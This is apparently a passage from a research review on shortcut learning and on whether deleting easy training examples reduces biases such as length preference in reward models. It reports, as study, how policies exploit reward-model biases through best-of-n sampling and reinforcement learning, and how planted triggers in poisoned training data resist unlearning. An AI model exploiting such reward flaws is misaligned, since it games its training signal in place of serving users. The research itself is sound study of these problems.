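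The team then tested language models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on overlapping words and similar cues. On its three parts, a model trained on all the data scored 88%, 28% and 22%. A model trained on the filtered data scored 94%, 46% and 39%, and one trained on a random subset of the same size scored 57%, 20% and 14%. Deleting predictable examples made the model rely less on these shortcuts. Dataset size does not explain the improvement, because the model trained on the random subset did worse than the one trained on all the data.

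The filter worked less well on photographs. After it had removed 60% of ImageNet, a large image dataset, the best network scored 10.4% on a collection of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% after training on a random subset and 20.6% after training on the full dataset. The filter may also have removed examples that were easy for good reasons. Under a stricter version of the filter for SNLI, human accuracy on the remaining examples was 77.8%, down from 88.1%. Doubtful labels among the hard examples could also explain part of that drop.

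Fazla and Hashemi ran a more direct test on four image datasets. They scored each training image by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label, and trained new networks on only a tenth of the images. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
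| Hardest 10% | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |

On every dataset, training on only the easiest images gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on a random sample of the same size. This supports the second premise, that easy examples tend to be the ones a shortcut gets right. The third premise has weaker support. Keeping only the hardest images was much better than random selection on two datasets and much worse on the other two, and it beat training on the full dataset only on Waterbirds.

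On UrbanCars-B, training on the hardest tenth of the examples gave an average accuracy of 56.6%, little better than guessing between two classes. The network had failed to learn the task, so its reliance on a shortcut was no longer the main problem. Worst-group accuracy was 28.5%, well below chance, which suggests that the network may have learned the shortcut in reverse. A similar reversal occurred in the earlier calculation, where deleting too many easy pairs produced a preference for short answers. But deleting 90% of the data is an extreme test, and a smaller cut might do less damage.

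### Which examples teach the shortcut

None of these experiments isolates which properties of an example lead a model to learn a shortcut. An image, like a preference pair, can be easy because of a shortcut, a core feature or both. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) separated these two causes by measuring how hard each image was before they added the shortcut.

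They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained a network on the unaltered images and recorded its error on each one after ten passes through the data. With no planted shortcut, this error mostly reflected how hard the core feature was to recognise. They then chose one class and drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 of its images, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. They trained another network from scratch on the altered set, drew the same line on every test image of a second class, and counted how many of those images the network assigned to the first class.

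The network misclassified nearly all the test images when the 100 images were the hardest in their class, and almost none when they were the easiest, even when the line was wider and so easier to learn. Groups of intermediate difficulty fell in between, and the effect grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

A network can also lose a shortcut that it learned early in training. Networks trained with the line only on easy images learned the shortcut at first and misclassified many test images during the first half of training, but this effect disappeared in the second half. When the line was on hard images, the effect stayed the same or grew.

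A likely explanation is that easy images soon lose their influence on the weights, as easy pairs do. On hard images, the line still reduces the loss, so the network keeps relying on it.

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test on text. They removed every MultiNLI example that contained a negation word and then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, about 0.05% of the remaining training set. They added the same word to test examples from the other two classes. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% when no training example contained "never", 55.2% when the 100 easiest contradictions did, and 1.0% when the 100 hardest did. Adding the word to hard examples lowered accuracy far more, but adding it to easy ones still lowered it by 12 points. The paper's conclusion that examples with simple core features do not contribute to shortcuts is therefore too strong for text.

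They also tested deletion on CelebA photographs, with a network trained to classify people as male or female. Half of the 5,000 men in the training set wore glasses and none of the 5,000 women did, which made glasses a shortcut to "male". Worst-group accuracy here was the accuracy on women with glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses raised this accuracy substantially. Deleting the easiest men with glasses did not raise it at all, even when 97% of them were deleted, leaving only 75.

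In this experiment, the network had measured difficulty with the glasses already in the photographs. Mulchandani and Kim argue that this matters little within the group that has the shortcut, because glasses look similar across photographs. Differences in difficulty within that group should therefore come mainly from the core feature.

### Strong and weak shortcuts

The strength of a shortcut affects whether the examples containing it are easy to learn. Mulchandani and Kim made two versions of CIFAR-10 by drawing a line on randomly chosen images of one class. In the version with the strong shortcut, the line was much easier to learn than the object, and almost all the images with the line were in the easier half of the data. In the version with the weak shortcut, the line was only slightly easier to learn than the object, and the images with it were spread evenly from easiest to hardest.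 The strong shortcut led the network to misclassify 58.0% of the test images, and the weak one 13.8%.

Existing datasets showed the same two patterns. In Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong, most images with a matching background were in the easier half. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data contained almost half of the examples with the shortcut, and the hardest quarter contained 15%. In CelebA, the men with glasses were spread evenly across easy and hard examples, so a network's early mistakes did not identify them.

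Choosing what to delete requires knowing which pattern applies. When the shortcut is weak, Mulchandani and Kim recommend deleting the hardest examples in each class. Some of these will contain both the shortcut and a difficult core feature, but there is no need to identify which ones. This worked on the CelebA photographs and on a set of ImageNet photographs, where it reduced how often a network misclassified dog sleds as skis because of the surrounding snow and trees.

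With a strong shortcut, the same rule would do harm. The hardest examples are then mostly those in which the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land, and the network learns from them not to rely on the background. The recommendation here is to delete only the hardest examples among those where the shortcut works, which requires labels showing where it works.

With such labels, Mulchandani and Kim raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. *Just Train Twice* had reached 86.7% and 72.6% without labels for the training data. On Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim also deleted enough images to make the two classes equal in size, so some of the gain there may come from balancing. On MultiNLI, group distributionally robust optimisation did better, at 77.7%. That method also needs the labels, but it keeps all the data and concentrates training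 on whichever group has the highest loss.

This also explains why *Just Train Twice* could help by repeating hard examples, while Mulchandani and Kim could help by deleting them. *Just Train Twice* mostly repeated examples for which the shortcut gave the wrong label. Mulchandani and Kim deleted examples for which it gave the right label but the core feature was difficult.

### Why deleting easy examples can leave the shortcut in place

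The proposal's second premise can thus be true while its third is false. Suppose that a shortcut points to the right class in 950 of 1,000 training examples and to the wrong one in the other 50, and that the easiest 500 are all examples where it works, so the second premise holds perfectly. Deleting those 500 leaves 450 examples where the shortcut works and 50 where it fails, so its accuracy falls only from 95% to 90%. According to the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived, the network originally learned the shortcut first if it was more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. After the deletion, the network still learns it first if it is more than 1.25 times as strong.

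Making the shortcut useless as a predictor would require deleting 900 of the 950 examples that contain it. Only 100 examples would then remain for learning the task, and the 50 that contain the shortcut would tend to be those with the most difficult core features. In the planted-line experiments, models learned the shortcut best from such examples.

The MultiNLI results fit this account. Mulchandani and Kim deleted between 20% and 33% of the data, choosing from examples that contained the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy improved when they deleted the examples with the hardest core features, but not when they deleted those with the easiest. The filter that worked on SNLI removed two thirds of the examples and remeasured predictability after each round, so it could keep removing a shortcut's examples as long as the shortcut still predicted the label. This may be why it worked when a single cut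 of the easiest examples did not.

### Rare shortcuts and deletion after training

If a few examples are enough to teach a shortcut, deletion has to remove nearly all of them. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a faint or obvious pattern to a few randomly chosen training images from one class. They measured how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the network's probability for that class by more than 10 percentage points. With the most conspicuous pattern, random noise covering the whole image, one to three examples among at least 50,000 had a clear effect. Networks often needed many more examples to learn small patterns, and some types of network did not learn them at all.

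Natural backgrounds had similar effects. In five of nine trials, ten training photographs that linked a setting such as autumn or water to one type of object made the network significantly more likely to predict that object in images with that setting. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed in the experiments with planted patterns, so a developer who checked only average performance would have missed the shortcut.

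The team then tried to remove the shortcut from networks that had already learned it. One method continued training for 70 more passes without the altered images. The other estimated how the weights would have differed without those images and adjusted them accordingly. Neither method noticeably reduced the effect, even though both used a complete list of the altered images. These failures do not count against deleting examples before training, since a network cannot learn a pattern it has never seen. But a developer who finds a shortcut in a finished reward model may have to retrain the model from scratch.

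Later work found that even retraining can fail if the list of bad examples is incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of a training set and then retrained without 80% of the manipulated examples, but the remaining 20% was enough to preserve the harmful effect. One method that edits a trained network's weights removed a planted trigger when given only 10% of the manipulated examples, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the manipulation confused two classes. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods still deteriorate quickly when less than 80% of the bad data is known. These were deliberate manipulations, which may be harder to remove than a natural preference for long answers. Still, a rule that deletes the easiest pairs is likely to miss many of the pairs that teach a length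 bias, because some of those are hard.

### What changes with preference pairs

Most of these experiments assume that labels are correct. Mulchandani and Kim, for example, define the core feature as one that is present in every example and fully predicts the class. But a preference pair may have a high loss only because the annotator chose the worse answer. In the earlier example, annotators made that mistake in 120 of the 1,000 pairs, or 12%. Deleting half of the easy pairs raises the proportion to 19%. Deleting the hardest pairs would reduce it, so any benefit might come from cleaner labels and have nothing to do with shortcuts.

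The planted line and the glasses also never appeared in the wrong class during training, so no example directly taught the network to ignore them. Preference datasets usually include many pairs in which the shorter answer won, and these pairs limit how strongly a reward model learns to favor length. As a result, 100 hard pairs are less likely to create a strong length bias in a large dataset. Keeping the pairs that oppose the bias also becomes more important, and deleting the hardest pairs could remove many of them.

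Another difference, the length of training, favours the proposal. The CIFAR-10 networks went through their data 160 times, and the shortcut they learned from easy images faded only in the second half of training. Reward models may get only a few passes, so deleting easy pairs could help them more than the final CIFAR-10 results suggest. Mulchandani and Kim did not test deletion with such short training.

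Finally, a classifier's test images are fixed, while a policy changes its answers to raise their reward model scores. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in ten because of its length, which might look tolerable on a fixed test set. If a policy samples 16 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them is overrated, and the selection favours that one. Reinforcement learning can go further by making such answers more common and longer than any in the training data. A method that seems to remove nearly all of a shortcut in classification could therefore still leave enough of it for a policy to exploit.

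## Whether easy preference pairs carry shortcuts

Researchers have tested whether shortcuts make real preference pairs easy by comparing reward margins with easily measured features, or by rewriting answers to change their style but not their content. Most of the early work was about answer length.

### Length and the pairs that reward models learn

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from votes on technical forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply to be better and one to be worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and then used it to train a policy.

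The policies' answers became longer during training. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the team sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The gain within bands was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had started close to the length limit.

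They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers.

The preference labels alone do not explain such a strong length bias. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. It was strongest in WebGPT, where the longer answer was preferred least often.

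The team trained the reward models for five passes and averaged each pair's reward margin over the last four to see which pairs the models had learned. Most margins were close to zero. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with large positive margins and the shorter one in pairs with large negative margins. The easiest pairs were therefore mostly those in which the longer answer was the right choice, as the second premise predicts.

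However, any model whose scores follow length will have its largest margins on pairs with large differences in length, no matter how it came to rely on length. The pattern is good evidence that the models relied on length, but not that they learned to do so from the easy pairs. Averages over later passes also cannot show which pairs a model learned first.

### Removing easy pairs and adding them

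Singhal and colleagues also changed the training pairs in three ways. They kept about half of the pairs, which the paper describes as the low-confidence ones, although the cut-offs it prints do not define a consistent range. They balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer answers won as often as they lost at each size of length difference. Finally, they added random pairings, in which an answer to the prompt counted as chosen and an answer to some other prompt as rejected. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between length and reward:

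| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| All, plus random pairings | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Keeping only the low-confidence half of the preference pairs is close to removing the easily learned ones. This substantially weakened the length correlation only on Stack, where accuracy also fell by more than 10 points. Policies trained against these reward models won 44% of comparisons with the standard policies on WebGPT and Stack, and tied on RLCD. Their answers were much shorter on WebGPT, at 141 tokens, but about the same length on the other two datasets.

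Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but left the WebGPT reward model little better than chance. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, so label imbalance cannot have been its only cause. The best result was on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons.

The results for random pairings are the hardest to reconcile with removing easy pairs. These pairs were easy, and on WebGPT their large margins set them apart from the original data, yet adding them weakened the length correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. They were easy because one answer was off topic, which a reward model can detect only by using the prompt. Some of the effect may have come from balancing length, since the off-topic answers that lost in these pairs had won for their own prompts, and winners tended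 to be longer. The resulting policies had mixed win rates against the standard policy, at 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

Length is not a shortcut in every preference dataset. When the team trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation with length was about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is often the most harmless answer.

### Length bias in 2025 and 2026

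Length still affects current reward models, but no longer always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* tested five models on school maths questions, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the others fewer than 190. An unbiased model would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with and without padding, but none of the five did.

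The oldest model performed at chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The paper cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that had already found this problem.

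### How easily a model can extract a feature

A slight imbalance in the labels could produce a strong bias partly because length is much easier for a model to detect than quality. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested the general idea on GPT-2, a small language model, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They trained it to continue film reviews in a positive or negative tone, depending on a target feature of the prompt. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating.

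They used minimum description length to measure how easy each feature was to extract. This length is the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels, along with a classifier that predicts them, to someone who already has the prompts. If a classifier becomes accurate after few examples, the number is small and the feature is easy to extract.

In the first experiment, the target and the shortcut always appeared together in training, so the policy could earn full reward by following either. The team then tested it on prompts with only one of them. The policy earned more reward on these prompts when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. When the shortcut was easier to extract, the policy tended to follow it instead.

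The team then added counterexamples, training prompts that contained the shortcut without the target. When the target was easiest to extract, the shortcut did not mislead the policy even without counterexamples. In other tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1% or 5% of the training prompts to prevent this, and in the hardest task, which involved counting spaces, 50%. Even at these rates, the policy in most tasks did not reliably respond to the target when it appeared without the shortcut.

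Deleting pairs in which a shortcut works raises the share of counterexamples, which should help if there were too few before. But choosing the longer response would have been wrong in roughly 40% of the pairs that Singhal and colleagues used, and their reward models still became biased toward length. If quality is very hard for a reward model to learn, a higher share of counterexamples may not be enough.

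This evidence is indirect because the experiments used no preference pairs. The features were in the prompts, and the reward was always based on the correct feature. The results therefore concern what a policy learns from a correct reward, not how errors arise in a reward model.

### Separating style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style of an answer separately from its correctness. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, maths, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model wrote three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting.

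Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer is more elaborate in style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. Here "easy" refers to how the team built the comparison, not to training loss.

Suppose a reward model gives c points for being right and s points for the more elaborate style. Its margin is c + s on easy comparisons, c on normal ones and c − s on hard ones. With c = 0.5 and s = 1, the margins are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the model ranks the easy pairs correctly and the hard pairs incorrectly. If these were training pairs, their losses would be 0.20, 0.47 and 0.97, even though the difference in content is the same.

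One real model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

The model with the highest overall score in 2024 judged 89.0% of easy comparisons correctly, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Most of the top 20 showed the same pattern, but one scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently preferred plain answers. The gap also appears in newer work. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on about 75,000 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset, as the starting point for a debiasing method. This starting model scored 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones.

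RM-Bench changes the style of an answer while trying to keep its content fixed, so these results are stronger evidence that style can make a pair easy than a correlation would be. But the styles in its test pairs were altered deliberately, and ordinary training pairs may differ less in style.

### Pairs made by two fixed generators

Shortcuts can also come from the way developers produce pairs. In "delta learning", a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as chosen, so nobody has to judge the answers. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what makes it good.

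Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a fraction p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction p_r. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when it does not separate the answers, can pick the chosen one with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Producing more pairs with the same two models does not change that rate.

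With two models from the Qwen3 family, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of preference pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that drew on many models and used a language model as judge. Answers from pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such difference in length, so the team looked at formatting. They gave a simple classifier eleven features, such as bold text and hash marks, from answers to maths questions. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one, was 83% for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair, which the team had picked as an extreme case.

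The team then trained policies with DPO. Policies trained on pairs from two models ranked their own training pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than policies trained on the judged dataset, but did worse on benchmarks. Training a small OLMo 2 model on the judged dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on data from two models lowered that score by 0.1 points on average.

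This does not show that style caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues thought it impractical to control every stylistic feature in such a varied dataset, so they drew answers from nine models instead, still without a judge. Average benchmark gains increased for three of the four policies tested, but remained well below those from the judged dataset. Wrong labels could also have contributed, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Some pairs may have been easy because the larger model's answers were much better.

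If style was the cause, deleting the easiest pairs would probably not have solved the problem. The same two models wrote every pair, so the remaining pairs would still differ in style in much the same way.

A shortcut can also enter a dataset by accident. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in one part of the Skywork data, every rejected answer contained a stray marker used to open a chat turn, and no chosen answer did. A reward model could rank all of these pairs correctly from the marker alone. *RM-R1* dropped that whole part of the data, which required knowing about the marker but not measuring any losses.

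### Pairs that are easy for good reasons

A pair can also be easy because the rejected answer is false, off topic or harmful. People's strongest preferences reflect both these faults and differences in style. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told annotators to mark an answer as "much better" if only that answer was correct or only that answer followed all the instructions. The label also covered major differences in readability and formatting.

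Which reason dominates seems to depend on the subject. The first three columns of this table give the accuracy of the reward model from *Patterning in Practice* on RM-Bench. Each easy comparison has a hard counterpart with the two styles exchanged, so the two accuracies limit how many of the model's correct rankings can survive the exchange. The last column gives that range, calculated from the other figures:

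| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correct easy rankings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 23–33% |
| Maths | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 11–24% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 3–40% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 97–98% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 74–78% |

In maths, at least three quarters of the correct easy rankings depended on the right answer having the more elaborate style. For harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal, almost none did. The model also ranked 92.2% of pairs correctly, when the styles matched, for harmless requests that sound alarming, where refusing is the wrong answer. A model that simply rewarded refusals would do well on the harmful requests but fail on these.

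In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found that content played a similar role in a reward model trained on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the features of each answer, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. In an earlier version of the model, trained without these pairs, the figures were −0.85 and 1.40, so training on the pairs had shifted the reward from style towards content.

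GPT-4 Turbo's own preferences agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked incorrectly. Many high-loss pairs may therefore have doubtful labels, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share some biases.

A false answer does not always make a pair easy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that factual errors lowered the overall scores people gave much less than unwarranted refusals did. If annotators often overlook such errors, their preferences give a reward model little training signal for detecting them.

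No known study has measured how many low-loss pairs are easy because of a shortcut and how many because of a real difference in quality. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) used a language model to sort maths pairs by how obvious the error in the rejected solution was, and put 2,674 pairs with obvious errors and poor reasoning in an "easy pool". But it defined that pool by the content of the solutions rather than by training loss, so the pool leaves out any pairs that are easy because of a shortcut.

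The survival rates in the table are closer to the missing measurement, but they cover every comparison the model ranked correctly, including those with small margins. A direct test would be to take the low-loss pairs from a real training set, swap the styles of the two answers in each pair, and count how many pairs still have a large margin.

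## Comparisons of easy and hard preference pairs as training data

Researchers can also train one model on easy pairs and another on hard pairs and compare the results, without asking why a pair is easy. Easy pairs work better in most of these experiments, hard pairs in a few, and something in between in others. But the experiments usually compare small subsets with each other, so they do not show whether a developer with the full dataset should delete its easiest pairs.

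The most common test is AlpacaEval 2. A policy answers 805 prompts, and a language model, usually a version of GPT-4, compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the policy wins. Because the judging model tends to pick long answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. The most common training set is UltraFeedback, whose roughly 61,000 labels come from GPT-4's scores for each answer in the set.

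### Evidence for easy pairs

Gao and colleagues turned their measure of difficulty into a training method called Selective DPO. They split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and used each model to compute the loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. They then trained a fresh policy on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, in order from easy to hard. Leaving out the hard pairs produced most of the benefit, and the ordering added little.

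On UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B trained without the hard pairs had a win rate of 28.9%, against 12.5% for ordinary DPO on all the pairs. Llama 3 8B reached 25.3%, against 15.5%. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the figures for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper. But in the study's own comparison under identical settings, with a reward model as judge, including the hard pairs still lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models.

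In a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs, the three easiest each had a plain chosen answer and a rejected one full of childish giggling and bouncing. One of the three hardest pairs had the gushing answer as the chosen one, which Gao and colleagues consider a labelling mistake. The giggling is an obvious stylistic cue, but it also makes the answers bad. Deleting the easy pairs would therefore remove examples that teach a policy to avoid this style and keep one that encourages it.

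Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a mathematical reason to prefer large margins. If many people compared the same two answers, a fraction p would choose the more popular one, but a dataset usually records a single choice. The loss computed from that one label therefore differs from the average loss over many labels. When the label is the popular choice, the squared difference is

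(1 − p)² m²

The paper writes the average over a dataset as a product of two factors, one for p and one for m, and considers only the first. It concludes that pairs with p close to 1 are best. But in the Bradley-Terry model p = σ(m), so the two factors change together. The squared difference is zero for a tie, peaks near m = 1.3 and then falls, which gives no reason to drop near-ties. Including unpopular labels makes the average p(1 − p)m². The earlier single-feature example used this expression to measure how informative a pair is, so choosing pairs to make it small would discard the most informative ones.

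The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its derivation, partly because they cover the whole pipeline. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs, choosing those with the largest absolute margins, trained a new reward model on them, and used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with the chosen answers in the test set. With the best-performing share for each model, the win rate rose from 64.8% to 69.9% for a model with 3 billion parameters, from 80.1% to 89.8% for Llama 2 7B, and from 64.3% to 75.0% for Mistral 7B. Picking the best of several shares exaggerates such gains. The best random subset for Mistral also beat the full dataset, by 4.5 points.

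The new reward models ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as the old ones, but their average σ(m) on those pairs was higher, meaning they were more confident. Since a larger reward acts like a lower β, the policies may have improved partly because they moved further from the starting model.

*Less is More* gives a theory with a similar implication. Random label errors shrink a reward model's weights towards zero, and selecting pairs with large margins enlarges them again. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, deleting easy pairs weakened the whole reward. The theory is about the size of the weights and does not imply a better balance between core and shortcut features.

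The same paper has the clearest comparison of easy, ambiguous and contradictory pairs. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, chosen by the margin from an outside reward model or by the implicit margin from a small policy. GPT-4 judged the results on three tasks, with these win rates in per cent:

| 2,000 pairs chosen by | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
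|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Outside margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Outside margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Outside margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
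| No selection (all pairs) | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on a random draw in all six comparisons, and pairs with negative margins gave worse results still. The pairs with the most positive margins beat the random draw in four of the six. In one of the exceptions, on summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than the random draw and worse than the pairs near zero. This exception matters here because the implicit margin is the measure closest to training loss. The small policy may have learned a shortcut that the outside reward model had not, since requiring a large margin from both models raised the win rate to 83.3%.

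How quickly a model learns a pair depends partly on the other pairs in its training set, which complicates using learning speed to identify a type of pair. When the team trained only on the most negative pairs, the loss fell about as quickly as on the most positive ones. A model learns a wrong preference easily if the rest of its training set does not contradict it.

Because scoring models can be unreliable, Wibisono and colleagues assumed access to an ideal one. They trained reward models, and they trained policies with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, even when the scores were noisy, and especially for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

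This is good evidence for keeping pairs with a large real difference in quality, like the one about boiling an egg. But an ideal reward model does not give a large margin to a pair in which the chosen answer is merely longer, so the experiment leaves out the pairs that the proposal would delete.

### Evidence for hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They argue that models learn more from pairs with small margins because the loss is steeper there. They scored pairs by the implicit margin of a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO and kept the 10% with the lowest margins. They then trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and policies from a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

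The first three columns of numbers below give each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The last three give the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. All are in per cent:

| Dataset | Accuracy, hardest 10% | Accuracy, random 10% | Accuracy, all pairs | Win rate, hardest 10% | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all pairs |
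|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat training on a random tenth in all eight comparisons. The advantage in win rate was only about 1 point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts. Using all the pairs still gave the more accurate reward model on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, the hardest tenth raised accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered it on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%.

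Qi and colleagues also varied the share of pairs they kept from SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences. This experiment comes closest to a direct test of the proposal. Deleting the easiest half of the pairs produced a reward model with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the model trained on everything, as one would expect if easy pairs have little influence on the weights. Deleting the easiest 85% raised accuracy slightly, to 71.1%, and deleting the easiest 95% lowered it to 62.8%.

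Some of the benefit may come from length. The selected answers were longer than average, and choosing the longest pairs in Skywork gave more than a quarter of the improvement over random selection.

The argument about slopes also fits the selection rule poorly, because it assumes that the scoring model ranks the pairs correctly, whereas the rule selects the pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones. If the model's ranking contradicts more than a tenth of the labels, it contradicts every label in the selected tenth. In *Less is More*, such pairs were by far the worst training data. The two papers used different scoring models and policies, and it is unclear which difference accounts for the conflict.

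### Evidence for the middle of the range

Developers often make preference pairs by sampling several answers from the policy, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the best with the worst, which makes the pairs as easy as possible. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 ways of pairing answers by their scores, on four models. Pairing the best with the worst gave the lowest training loss, but the length-controlled win rate was higher when the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer scored two below it.

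A gap of four standard deviations is still wide, so this is more a case against the most extreme pairs than for hard ones. The highest-scoring answer out of many is also the one the reward model is most likely to have overrated, as in best-of-n sampling, so avoiding it could help even if easy pairs do no harm in general. This method also changes the answers in a pair without dropping the prompt, so it should reduce coverage less than deletion does.

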